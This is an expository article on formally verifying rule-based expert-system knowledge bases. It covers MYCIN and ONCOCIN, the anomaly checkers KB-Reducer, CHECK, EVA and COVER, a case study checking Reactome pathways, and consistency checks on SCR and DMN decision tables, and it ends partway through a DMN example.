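# Formal specification and verification of rule-based knowledge bases

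## Rule-based knowledge bases and what it means to verify one

A rule-based knowledge base stores expert knowledge as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a particular case and draws conclusions, such as a likely diagnosis or a probable fault in a machine. Programs of this kind that do a specialist's work are called expert systems. From the 1970s on, researchers built them for medicine, computer configuration and aerospace. Since people might act on the results, the builders needed a way to check the quality of the rules. At first they mostly ran test cases and looked at the output. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, what was probably the first tool to examine the rules themselves appeared in 1982. Later work adopted more methods from software engineering, including mathematical proof.

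### Rules and the engine that applies them

MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, had a rule that MIT lecture slides list as Rule 27. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule contains nothing else. The inference engine determines when to try it and what to do if nobody knows the organism's shape. A builder could replace every medical rule with rules about jet engines and keep the same inference engine.

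Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, illustrates the division with a computer's help command. The directory of help files is the knowledge base, and the program that finds and displays the right file is the engine. Nobody would call the help command an expert, but it is still knowledge-based, because the term describes how a program is put together, however easy or difficult its task.

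Engines apply rules in two directions. Preece gives two rules: a professor has a doctorate, and anyone with a doctorate is a graduate. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. Given that Ada is a professor, it adds that she has a doctorate, then that she is a graduate, and it stops when no rule yields anything new. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the pattern: if A, then B; if B, then C; A holds, therefore C.

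In backward chaining the engine starts from a question, such as whether Ada is a graduate. It finds a rule that concludes she is a graduate if she has a doctorate, then a rule that concludes she has a doctorate if she is a professor. No rule concludes that anyone is a professor, so the engine needs that answer from the facts of the case or from the user. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* describes MYCIN's method as a procedure of this kind. To prove a goal, the engine first looks among the known facts. If the goal isn't there, it looks for a rule that concludes it and tries to prove each of the rule's conditions. If that fails too, it asks the user. Backward chaining suits a consultation because the engine asks the doctor only about facts that bear on the diagnosis. Forward chaining suits a stream of incoming data whose consequences nobody has asked about yet.

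### Reading the rules as logic

A knowledge base keeps knowledge in one place and in one format, so a second program can read it, whereas a conventional program mixes knowledge with the instructions for using it, across many lines. Morell treats a knowledge base and its inference engine as a deductive system. The rules and facts are the axioms, or statements taken as given, and the engine supplies the rules of inference, the permitted steps from one statement to the next. Whether a medical program could ever conclude that a patient is both male and pregnant then depends on what follows from the axioms, and an analyst can investigate this without running the program on any patient's data.

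Verification can't rely on the symbols alone, though. Morell imagines a knowledge base with two entries, that Joe is male and that Joe is pregnant. If "Joe" stands for a woman, the first entry is false; if it stands for the football player Joe Montana, the second is. A program that processes only the symbols has no basis for rejecting either. It also needs the statement that nobody is both male and pregnant. This is an integrity constraint, a condition that the facts and conclusions must always satisfy. Morell calls such additions metaknowledge, or knowledge about the knowledge, and regards them as indispensable to verification. He also distinguishes what a knowledge base contains at the outset from what the engine could add as it runs. Entries that are consistent at the outset can still lead to a contradiction after several inferences.

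The logical reading of consistency has limits, which Rushby (1988) discusses in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*. Suppose one rule concludes q and another concludes not-q, and both apply whenever p and r are true. The two rules are logically consistent, since both are true when p is false. But a patient for whom p and r are both true would get contradictory advice. Consistency in a rule base therefore has to be defined in terms of the cases the system may be given. Preece calls a possible set of input facts an environment. On his account, a rule base is inconsistent if some permissible environment leads to a combination of conclusions that experts have declared impossible.

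The meaning of a rule base also depends on the engine that runs it. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that a new fact may add conclusions but never removes one. Many engines are not monotonic because they treat whatever they cannot derive as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. In Rushby's example, an engine that cannot deduce that alligators are vegetarians assumes that they are not. A new fact about alligator diets may later remove that conclusion. Engines also often have to choose among several rules whose conditions all hold, and the choice can change the outcome. According to Preece, KB-Reducer, an early checking tool, gives fully meaningful results only for an engine that is monotonic, fires every rule whose conditions hold, and takes in all available facts before it starts. He adds that the tool stays useful when these assumptions are loosened somewhat. But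 he thinks the logical reading is too approximate for such checks to be very effective in languages where programmers use rules to script a sequence of actions.

Morell's suggestion that an off-the-shelf engine may need no verification of its own seems optimistic. Rushby points out that interpreters for Prolog, a widely used logic programming language, omit a check to run faster, and that without it their reasoning is unsound, meaning they can derive statements that do not follow.

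### Why ordinary testing fits badly

A tester needs to know the right answer, which for most software comes from a requirements document, at least in principle. In a review written for NASA with cockpit advice programs in mind, Rushby examined which established methods of software quality assurance would carry over to AI programs. He found that such programs generally had no requirements document. Builders wrote some rules, tried them, and added another whenever a case came out wrong. Morell reports the usual defence, that a specification would be more work than the knowledge base itself, and grants that this is sometimes true. But without a specification, errors can go unnoticed. Rushby observes that almost any diagnosis looks reasonable when it is made, and the mistake may be discovered only at an autopsy or when mechanics take the engine apart.

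Comparison with human experts fills part of the gap, at some expense. In one evaluation of MYCIN, a formal test on ten cases, a panel judged 65 per cent of the program's recommendations correct, while none of the nine people who took the same test scored above 62.5 per cent. R1, a program that worked out how to assemble VAX computers from their components, passed its acceptance trial on fifty orders, which the testers chose only because they were the latest to arrive. A year later a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them.

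More cases would help, but rules interact, and the number of combinations outruns any test plan. Thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion environments. Nor does it suffice to inspect the rules one or two at a time. Rushby gives a small set that includes these four:

- if P or Q, then A
- if Q or R, then B
- if A, then D
- if B, then not D

No two of the rules have the same conditions and opposite conclusions, so a checker that compares rules in pairs finds no contradiction. Yet together the rules produce one whenever Q is true, because the engine derives A and B, and from them both D and not-D.

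Rushby proposed splitting the specification into two parts. The first covers service requirements, such as input formats, speed and explanation facilities, which builders can state as strictly as for any other program. The second covers competence, where he separates the performance wanted from the worst performance allowed. AALPS, a program for loading army equipment onto transport aircraft, shows why this distinction helps. Nobody could say exactly what the best loading plan was, but everyone could agree that the aircraft must stay in balance at every stage of a parachute drop. A second program can check that by computing the centre of gravity.

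### Specification, verification and validation

The balance requirement becomes a formal specification when someone writes it in a language with exact mathematical meaning. A formal specification states what a system must do or must never do, but not how. It need not describe the whole system, since one important property is enough to check the system against.

Verification means checking that a system or rule base meets its specification or some stated formal property. Validation means checking that the system and its specification are right for their real-world purpose. Morell notes that a system with no documentation can still be validated by watching it in use, but there is nothing to verify it against. Authors use the terms differently. Preece, for example, uses "validation" as the general term and reserves "verification" for tests with a yes-or-no result.

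According to Rushby, verification can go wrong in two ways. The demonstration may contain a mistake, or it may be correct but rely on a specification that misses what the users needed. Better proof tools reduce only the first risk, and the second is a matter for validation. Meseguer and Preece (1995), in *Verification and validation of knowledge-based systems with formal specifications*, say that a formal specification gives both verification and validation something to work on, and that their results help to improve the specification.

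### Testing, model checking and proof

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and judging the results. It can reveal a fault, but it gives no information about the cases left out. Model checking automatically searches all the reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. The search is exhaustive, but the model may be simpler than the real system. A proof is an argument that the property must hold, and it can cover infinitely many cases at once. People often construct proofs with a theorem prover, a program that builds or checks each step and usually needs human guidance. This strictness can catch mistakes. Rushby's group, for example, found major flaws in a published proof about synchronising clocks when they tried to check it with their prover.

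He shows the difference between proof and testing on a toy system for bagging groceries, taken from a textbook by Winston. Large items go into a bag that is empty, or into one that holds large items and is not full. Medium items follow the same pattern. Small items go into any bag that is not full. A bag is full when it holds six large items, twelve medium or twenty-four small. The heaviest large item weighs four pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh two pounds each. A bag may break at thirty pounds, so the question is whether the rules can ever put that much weight in one bag.

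The shop sells six products, so there are 6^r possible orders of r items. Testing every order of up to a hundred items would take about 7.8 × 10^77 runs, but a proof takes a few lines. Empty bags are safe, so the proof only has to check whether any rule can make a safe bag unsafe. Before the large-item rule applies, a bag holds at most five large items, or twenty pounds; afterwards it holds at most twenty-four pounds. For medium items the figures are twenty-two and twenty-four pounds. The small-item rule fails because "full" is defined by bulk, while bags break from weight. Fourteen small items can weigh twenty-eight pounds and still leave the bag far from full, and the next item brings it to thirty pounds.

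A model checker could find the same fault using a model that records only how many items of each size a bag holds and assumes every item has its maximum weight. It would report a sequence of steps that ends in an overloaded bag.

Rushby was nonetheless wary of rule bases themselves. He cites a comparison by Pearce of two programs for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first program's 110 rules by hand. A checking tool found seven problems in them, and the program diagnosed ten of fourteen simulated faults. Software generated the second program's 75 rules from a model of how the power system works. The tool found no problems in these rules, the program diagnosed all fourteen faults correctly, and development took half as long. Fourteen faults on one satellite is weak evidence, but the reasoning behind it is stronger, because a model provides something independent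 to check the rules against. Rushby recommended that developers of critical applications abandon rule sets that have no causal model behind them. This is feasible for machines that people designed, but in medicine, as he concedes, the experts themselves may have little more than rules of thumb.

### Three questions to ask of a knowledge base

Verification checks whether the contents of a knowledge base are intact and consistent. They are intact if the rules in use are the ones the experts approved, with none lost or altered. They are consistent if no permitted environment leads the rules to conclusions that exclude one another. The usual warning signs, called anomalies, are redundant rules, conflicts, loops and gaps, any of which may turn out to be harmless.

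Completeness requires a knowledge base to reach at least one final conclusion for every permitted environment. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, since a knowledge base with a single true rule is consistent but nearly useless because it covers so few cases. Morell traces failures of completeness to three causes: the system's language cannot express the problem, the knowledge is missing, or the engine is too weak to draw the conclusion from the knowledge it has.

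A proof about a knowledge base applies only when the knowledge is used within its limits. For example, the proof about large grocery items holds only while none of them weighs more than four pounds. If the shop starts stocking five-pound melons, six of them reach the breaking point, although no rule has changed and every step of the proof is still valid. Even within its limits, correct knowledge can lead to harmful advice, and the RED project later reflected this by distinguishing intrinsic from consequential safety. Morell wanted builders to record the limits of each piece of knowledge, its source, and how long it should stay in the system. A checker cannot recover this information from the rules alone, and in 1989 he found that even MYCIN and its successor ONCOCIN had recorded less of it than he thought necessary.

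## The ONCOCIN rule checker and the tools that followed it

Stanford researchers wrote the 1982 tool for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The patients were in protocols, formal experiments that compared treatments for a particular cancer. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe protocol documents of 40 to 60 pages and treatments with as many as ten drugs. A large cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols at once. Doctors in a busy clinic often relied on memory for doses and tests, so some patients got too little treatment or suffered undue side effects. ONCOCIN held the protocols as rules and recommended doses and tests at each visit, which the doctor could accept or change.

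Rule 75 sets the dose of every drug in two drug combinations, MOPP and PAVe. If this is the first treatment cycle after one that doctors stopped early, and the blood counts do not warrant a lower dose, the dose is 75 per cent of the previous one. The rule, like every ONCOCIN rule, concludes a value for a single quantity, called a parameter, and names the context in which it applies. Unlike MYCIN, ONCOCIN attaches no numerical weights to its conclusions. To find a parameter's value, the engine first tries rules that give definitions, then normal rules, then defaults, and stops when one succeeds.

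This makes conflicts hard to notice in use. If two normal rules prescribe different doses for the same patient, the engine stops at whichever it tries first, and the doctor sees a single dose with no sign of the conflict.

### One table for each conclusion

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that looks for such conflicts without running ONCOCIN. It first groups the rules that conclude about the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination, so that it can check each group separately. For each group, it collects the parameters used in the rules' conditions and builds a table with a row for every combination of their values. It then enters the rules that succeed in each row and compares their results.

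Two rules that succeed in the same situation conflict if they conclude different values, and are redundant if they conclude the same value. If two rules reach the same result but one has extra conditions, the rule with fewer conditions subsumes the other, because it succeeds whenever the stricter rule does. A row in which no rule succeeds points to a missing rule.

The worked example concerns the dose of cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to check whether the changes had caused errors. The rules depended on three conditions, so the table listed eight combinations.

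| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after significant radiation | Rules that succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80, default 76 | No problem |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 67, 667 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | Default 76 | No problem |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82, default 76 | No problem |
| Yes | No | Yes | 69, 600 | Conflict |
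| No | No | No | Default 76 | No problem |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, while Rule 76 raises the previous dose by 50. The program reports no conflict between them because Rule 76 is a default, which the engine reaches only after the normal rules have failed.

Rules 69 and 600 are both normal rules. Rule 600 gives the smaller of 250 milligrams and the previous dose. Rule 69 starts from the same figure but reduces it because of the blood counts. The patients in this row have blood counts that warrant a reduction, and they would not get one if the engine tried Rule 600 first.

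Both missing rules also concern patients with poor blood counts. For each, the program can draft a rule in English that fills in all the conditions and leaves the dose blank. An oncologist can then complete or reject the draft.

The builders ran the checker repeatedly while writing the knowledge base, before they could test the whole system on patients' cases. According to Suwa and colleagues, it suggested rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because a rule had the wrong context and was therefore put in the wrong table. The team published no totals, so readers cannot tell how common the errors were or how many would have changed a dose.

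In one useful false alarm, the program proposed a missing rule for a combination of values that made no sense. When the builders discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no parameters were really alternative values of a single parameter. In the book version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples of combinations that need no rule. The program had no information about which combinations to exclude, so an expert had to strike them out by hand. The experts also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

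### Definitions of the four anomalies

Other groups soon built their own checkers. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) presented CHECK, a program for rule bases written with an in-house tool at the aerospace company Lockheed. CHECK added searches for circular rules and for conditions that nothing could satisfy. But each group used its own terms. In CHECK, for instance, "redundant" covered only exact duplicates, and "missing rules" meant missing values of a single parameter. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) therefore defined the anomalies in logic and compared five tools against the definitions.

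Their definitions start from environments, the possible sets of input facts. A finding is a fact that no rule concludes, so it has to come from the user. A final hypothesis is a conclusion that the builder has declared to be an end result, such as a diagnosis. Integrity constraints take the form of impermissible sets, which are combinations of statements that experts have ruled out. A statement together with its negation is always impermissible, and so is any larger set that contains an impermissible one. All other environments are permissible. The four anomalies are then as follows:

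- Redundancy: removing a rule makes no difference to the final hypotheses in any permissible environment.
- Ambivalence: in some permissible environment, the rules lead to an impermissible set of conclusions. This is the failure of consistency described earlier, and most authors call it conflict.
- Circularity: the conclusion of each rule in a series is a condition of the next, and the conclusion of the last is a condition of the first, so that inference could go round for ever.
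- Deficiency: in some permissible environment, the rules lead to no final hypothesis. A knowledge base without deficiency is complete.

A rule can be redundant without duplicating another. Suppose a knowledge base has rules that a professor has a doctorate, that anyone with a doctorate has a bachelor's degree, and that anyone with a bachelor's degree is a graduate. A fourth rule, that a professor is a graduate, is redundant because it follows from the other three. A rule that can never fire is also redundant, such as one that requires someone to be an undergraduate and a graduate student at once. A typing error can also make a rule redundant, because if it concludes that someone is a "profesor", no other rule will use the result.

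Preece and colleagues illustrate ambivalence with two rules that each look sensible alone. Anyone enrolled in a graduate course is a graduate student, and anyone enrolled in an undergraduate course is an undergraduate. Experts have declared that nobody can be both, but if the university allows a student to take one course of each kind, the rules put that student in both categories.

### A gap worked through

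Their example of deficiency uses three findings: whether a person is a member of the university, is enrolled, and has a bachelor's degree. There are four rules:

1. If a person is a member and enrolled, then the person is a student.
2. If a student has a bachelor's degree, then the status is graduate student.
3. If a student has no bachelor's degree, then the status is undergraduate.
4. If a member has a bachelor's degree and is not enrolled, then the status is staff.

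The final hypothesis is the person's status, and "student" is an intermediate step. Three yes-or-no findings allow 2³ = 8 environments. Experts have declared that nobody can be enrolled without being a member, which rules out two environments and leaves six.

| Member | Enrolled | Bachelor's degree | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Graduate student |
| Yes | Yes | No | Undergraduate |
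| Yes | No | Yes | Staff |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | Impermissible |
| No | Yes | No | Impermissible |
| No | No | Yes | None |
| No | No | No | None |

The rules cover three of the six permissible environments. The other three need a decision from someone who knows the university. A member who is not enrolled and has no degree could well be a cook or a gardener, in which case the rules lack a category. The other two gaps concern people with no connection to the university. If the program will never have to deal with them, the builder can declare non-members impermissible, which closes both gaps without a new rule. Preece and colleagues note that experts need not list every impermissible set in advance, because the results of one round of checking often show which others are needed.

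### Faults along a chain of rules

The ONCOCIN checker compares rules directly, so it misses faults that arise only when one rule's conclusion satisfies another's condition. If p leads to q and q leads to r, a third rule that goes straight from p to r is redundant. Comparing pairs of rules doesn't reveal this, because no two of them have both the same condition and the same conclusion. Pairwise comparison also misses the conflict in Rushby's four rules from the previous section: if P or Q, then A; if Q or R, then B; if A, then D; if B, then not D.

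KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, deals with this by translating every conclusion back into findings. As Preece and colleagues describe it, the program builds a label for each conclusion, a list of the smallest sets of findings that lead to it. The program starts with rules whose conditions are all findings, then moves level by level to the rules that depend on those.

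For Rushby's rules, the procedure begins with A and B. Either P or Q is enough for A, so its label is {P}, {Q}. The label of B is {Q}, {R}. D follows from A and so has the same label, {P}, {Q}, while not-D follows from B and has the label {Q}, {R}. The program then compares the labels of D and not-D. The set {Q} is in both, so Q alone produces a contradiction. The program also combines {P} from the first label with {R} from the second. A case with both P and R is permissible unless experts have declared that the two exclude each other, and it too leads to D and not-D, even if Q is false. In KB-Reducer, this is a potential contradiction, because a further constraint could still rule the case out.

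The labels also bring the experts' constraints to bear on redundancy. In another university example, the first rule again makes enrolled members students, and students without a degree are undergraduates. A separate rule makes anyone who is enrolled and has no degree an undergraduate. A last rule makes any member who teaches a member of staff, and experts have declared that nobody is both student and staff. The label for "undergraduate" has two entries:

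- {enrolled, no degree}
- {member, enrolled, no degree}

Everyone who is enrolled must be a member, so the two entries describe the same people, and the builder can delete either of the two rules that conclude "undergraduate". The labels for "student" and "staff" are {member, enrolled} and {member, teacher}. Combined, they describe an enrolled member who teaches. No constraint forbids this, so KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction. Universities employ teaching assistants, so the experts may be wrong that students and staff never overlap.

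KB-Reducer can't build labels for rules that form a circle. It detects the circle, but the builder has to break it before the program can check for anything else. It doesn't check for gaps. In the first version, which rules it reported as redundant depended on the order in which it computed the labels, an error that a later version corrected.

Lockheed's second checker, EVA, reached similar results by proving theorems. To check whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions are true, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. To look for conflicts, it tries to prove a set of statements that the builder has declared incompatible. It works backwards through the rules and assumes that the user has supplied each finding it reaches. If it can prove all the statements together, the assumed findings describe a case in which the knowledge base would contradict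 itself.

*Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, gives an example with two rules: anything new and big is expensive, and anything broken and big is not expensive. EVA was to ask the developer whether something could be new, big and broken at once. If the developer answered no, the program would store that answer as a constraint and use it in later checks.

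EVA could also use declared synonyms to find conflicts between rules. When several people write a knowledge base, one may write "sub" where another writes "submarine". A rule that concludes "sub" then conflicts with one that concludes "not submarine", but EVA could detect this only if someone had declared the two words synonyms. The developers also planned to check the constraints against each other. For example, if children may be aged 0 to 12 and persons 1 to 110, one of the ranges must be wrong, since every child is a person. Much of EVA was still at the design stage when the developers described it. Preece and colleagues later complained that papers on EVA did not clearly separate finished work from plans and presented only toy examples.

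### The search for gaps, and what checking costs

Searching for gaps is harder than searching for conflicts, because the checker has to consider cases that no rule mentions. The ONCOCIN checker listed every combination of parameter values. A table with p parameters of m values each needs mᵖ rows. ONCOCIN's contexts kept each table small, but many knowledge bases cannot be divided this way. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90 per cent of the rules concluded values for the same parameter, so nearly all the rules would have ended up in one enormous table.

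Checking each table separately also raises false alarms. Suppose L leads to M, not-L leads to N, and N leads to M. The table for M contains only the first and last rules, so the ONCOCIN checker would report that nothing covers not-L, even though not-L leads to M through N.

Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal designed COVER to search for gaps along whole chains. The user picks the final conclusions to check, and COVER works backwards to find the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each, much as KB-Reducer does with its labels. It then generates possible environments and looks for any that contribute to none of these conclusions. To limit the number of environments, COVER combines parameters only if the existing rules relate them. It also tries small environments first, so that it can skip any larger environment that contains a gap it has already found.

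The second shortcut makes the reports short, though not always precise. Preece and colleagues illustrate it with three rules. An enrolled person without a degree is an undergraduate, a person with a degree who is not enrolled is staff, and a person with a degree who teaches is a professor. COVER reports two gaps: people who are not enrolled and have no degree, and people who do not teach. Taken literally, the second gap is too broad, because the rules still classify an undergraduate who does not teach. Apart from people in the first gap, the only non-teachers the rules miss are graduate students, who are enrolled and already have a degree. COVER's report means that no rule uses the fact that someone does not teach, and the builder has to work out who is affected. Preece and colleagues defend the short form because the older method would list a value for every parameter in every missing case,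 which with 49 parameters would mean 49 values for each reported gap.

In two trials, COVER generated far fewer environments than a full listing would contain. One knowledge base had 162 rules and 16 parameters with six possible values each. A full listing would contain 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹², environments (Preece and colleagues print 1.7 × 10¹³, which is 6¹⁷). COVER generated 168,000. The other had 144 rules and 49 parameters with three possible values each, which gives 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations. COVER generated 11,000. However, if a builder has forgotten that two facts matter in combination, and no rule relates them, COVER may never try them together. Preece and colleagues accept this because the alternative is to report masses of meaningless combinations.

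They sort checks into three levels by computing time. The fastest look only at how the rules connect, and they find misspelt conclusions, conditions that nothing can satisfy, loops and missing values. Their running time is linear, so twice as many rules take about twice as long. Comparing every rule with every other takes quadratic time, since n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 162 rules, that is 13,041 comparisons, which a computer can still do easily.

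Checking whole environments takes exponential work in the worst case, because KB-Reducer has to consider whether each finding is true, false or irrelevant. That makes 3ⁿ environments for n findings, or about 850 billion for 25 findings. Ginsberg argued that the worst case would be rare, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished all those cases. On a knowledge base of 570 rules, KB-Reducer generated 35,000 environments and took ten hours of computing time on a workstation of the period. Preece reports that none of the seven Boeing systems examined with a later version came near the worst case either, though that version's developers still found that it needed a great deal of computation. Faster computers shorten the running time, but the worst case still grows exponentially. If the rules use full first-order logic, in which statements can range over all objects, no program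 can settle every case.

COVER therefore runs the three levels separately. A builder can repeat the quick checks after every few new rules and leave the slow ones, which often took hours, until after a major change. Running the quick checks first also keeps the reports readable. Suppose two rules both lead to N, a third leads from N to M and a fourth from N to not-M. The fault lies in the last two rules, and comparing pairs of rules finds it at once. Checking whole chains would report the same fault for every route to N.

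### Anomalies that are not faults

Some anomalies are deliberate. A builder may add a shortcut rule, such as the one from professor straight to graduate, to make the program run faster. Some knowledge bases pair a strict rule with a looser fallback and rely on the engine to try the strict one first. Preece and colleagues think a tool should still warn about such pairs. Another engine might try the rules in a different order, and the builder may never have written down that the order matters. Shortcuts are also risky, since someone who later changes the longer chain has to remember to change the shortcut too.

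The effect of a redundant rule also depends on the engine. In ONCOCIN, where the search ends at the first success, a duplicate does no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. In a system that adds up weighted evidence, such as MYCIN, a duplicate counts the same evidence twice and makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. But Suwa and colleagues point out that an expert may have written the stricter of two overlapping rules on purpose, to add a little weight in special cases. They regarded only conflict as a definite error.

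Circular rules are common too. "Anyone with a degree is a graduate" and "any graduate has a degree" form a circle. But many engines check for loops, and the two rules work well as long as the user can supply either fact. Stachowitz and colleagues define an ancestor as a parent, or as a parent of an ancestor. The second half uses the term being defined, which is harmless as long as the first half is there to end the recursion. EVA was designed to check that recursive rules have such an ending case.

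Even when an anomaly comes from a mistake, the obvious repair may be wrong. Suppose one rule concludes M from L₁ and L₂, and another concludes M from L₁ alone. The first rule is redundant, so a builder might delete it. But the second rule may have been meant to require both L₁ and L₃, with L₃ left out by mistake. In that case, the deletion would remove the correct rule and keep the faulty one.

The reverse problem, a missed error, is more serious for a system such as ONCOCIN. If someone had typed 2,500 milligrams instead of 250 in Rule 80, the table would have looked just as sound, because no other normal rule covers the same patients. Preece regards this as a basic limit of all such tools, since they have access only to the text of the existing rules, not to facts about the world.

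### Results from working knowledge bases

Most of the published examples are small, but researchers have also tried the tools on systems in real use. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge-Base Verification*, applied one anomaly detector to five of them. Preece's survey reports that COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health services, whose tasks included diagnosis and planning. The checks that need the least computation, which look only at how rules connect, found the highest percentage of the faults. These checks take minutes, so they are practical for large rule bases. KB-Reducer also found a variety of faults in the seven Boeing systems. EVA, the most ambitious of the tools, was no longer in use at Lockheed or anywhere else by the time of the survey, partly because its Prolog code was hard to move to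 other machines.

Reactome is a public knowledge base of the chemical reactions in the human body, which expert biologists write and editors maintain. It groups reactions into pathways, such as the steps by which the liver breaks down glycogen. Racunas, Shah and Fedoroff wanted to use it as a source for a program that evaluates biological hypotheses, and decided to proofread it first (*A case study in pathway knowledgebase verification*, 2006). They treated each reaction much like a rule: if its inputs and catalysts are present, then its outputs are present. A pathway is complete if everything each step needs comes from earlier reactions or from a list of substances assumed to be available from the start.

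The first public version, release 10, had 55 pathways of the kind they tested, with 742 reactions. Fourteen reactions left eight of the pathways incomplete. One of these pathways had a step that needed the protein ubiquitin, which no other reaction produced and which was not on the list of substances assumed to be present. Either recording a reaction that makes ubiquitin or adding it to the list would fix the gap.

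Eight pathways, two of them also incomplete, were inconsistent in the order of their steps. Reactome stores this order twice, once in the layout of the pathway and once as a link from each reaction to the one before it. In the pathway for the amino acid ornithine, the layout put the reaction that uses citrulline directly before the one that makes it, while the link gave the opposite order. A program that traced causes through the pathway could not have determined which order was correct. Four of the 55 pathways had gaps that reactions already stored elsewhere in Reactome could fill.

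Racunas and colleagues assumed that every catalyst was available, because Reactome did not record where catalysts came from. Without this assumption, all the pathways would have failed and the test would have been useless. They also assumed that each individual reaction was correct, because Reactome did not store the experimental data behind it. In 18 pathways, the layout contained extra steps between two directly linked reactions. They did not consider this anomaly a defect, since it was unsurprising for processes whose exact order biologists had not yet worked out.

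Racunas and colleagues ran the same tests on the next four releases. The share of reactions that caused inconsistencies fell steadily as Reactome grew. Incompleteness rose, which they attribute to newly added pathways that may have been less well understood. After reviewing the results, the Reactome team corrected specific errors and decided to add the test scripts to its quality control before each release.

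## Decision tables with numeric thresholds

ONCOCIN's checker could list every case in eight rows because its table recorded only whether the blood counts called for a lower dose, not the counts themselves. Many rules test numbers directly, such as a rule that starts a pump when pressure falls below a limit or one that approves a loan when income is above a threshold. If a gauge can read any whole number from 0 to 2,000, two gauges give about four million combinations, and the possible values of a quantity with decimals cannot all be listed.

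Builders can shorten the list of value combinations by dividing each quantity's range at the thresholds in the rules, since all values between two neighbouring thresholds satisfy the same conditions. But ten thresholds make eleven intervals, so seven quantities with ten thresholds each still give 11⁷, or more than 19 million, combinations. Each new threshold also requires dividing a range again. Checkers for numeric rules therefore work directly on the conditions instead of listing combinations.

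### Requirements tables for an aircraft

Engineers often write requirements as tables, which are easier to read than logical formulas. Software Cost Reduction (SCR), a method that uses such tables, grew out of a late-1970s requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a program that checks SCR tables.

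Their small example is a simplified safety system for a nuclear reactor. It injects coolant when water pressure falls too low, unless an operator has overridden the injection. The specification first divides the pressure into three modes, with two constants, Low and Permit, as the boundaries. The mode is TooLow below Low, High from Permit upwards, and Permitted in between. A condition table then gives the setting for each mode:

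| Mode | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
|---|---|---|
| High or Permitted | Always | Never |
| TooLow | Overridden | Not overridden |

The program checks each row for coverage (completeness) and disjointness (consistency). Coverage means that at least one condition in the row always holds: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ = true, where ∨ means "or". Disjointness means that no two conditions can hold together: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ = false for every pair, where ∧ means "and". If both cells of the last row contained "overridden", the row would fail both checks, because injection would be both on and off after an override and would have no setting without one.

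Checking a table with numeric thresholds requires arithmetic. From Permitted, the system moves to High when the pressure reaches Permit, and to TooLow when it falls below Low. To show that these moves never conflict, the checker has to prove that no pressure is both at least Permit and less than Low. The proof needs the assumption that Permit is greater than Low, which is not in the table. Heitmeyer and colleagues point out that no program can settle every question of this kind, so the user may have to help with some.

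The team tried the checker on a revised version of the A-7 document. It reported 19 errors in 36 condition tables, of which 17 were real, all of them gaps. Nine tables or rows left out the third possible value of the same variable. Three more gaps arose because the revised document had four steering phases where the old one had three, and nobody had updated some of the tables. Heitmeyer and colleagues say that reviewers miss gaps more easily than conflicts because both sides of a conflict are in the table. To notice a gap, a reader has to know every value a variable can take, and the A-7 document listed those values elsewhere or not at all.

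The tables for changing modes were much larger, with 700 rows in all. The checker compared 4,319 pairs of conditions in these tables and reported 57 conflicts, though a few probably involve events that cannot happen. One conflict occurs if the Doppler radar starts working while the aircraft is between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude and certain other conditions hold. Two rows then apply, and they put the navigation system into different modes.

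The checks took 245 seconds in total. A team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the flight software had reviewed the document before publication, and both had missed many of these errors. The experiment covered only the document, so it does not show how many of the errors had reached the aircraft's software.

### Business tables and their hit policies

Businesses keep rules about matters such as loans and prices in similar tables. The Object Management Group, an industry body, published a standard for these tables, Decision Model and Notation (DMN), in 2015. Each row of a DMN table is a rule, with columns for inputs and outputs. An input cell may hold a value, an interval, a list of alternatives, or a dash for "any value".

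This example table is for an imaginary drug and applies only to adults. Kidney clearance measures how fast the kidneys remove a substance from the blood, in millilitres per minute.

| Rule | Age | Kidney clearance | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 18 to 64 | 30 or more | Full |
| R2 | 65 or more | 60 or more | Full |
| R3 | Any | Under 30 | No drug |
| R4 | 60 or more | 50 to 70 | Half |

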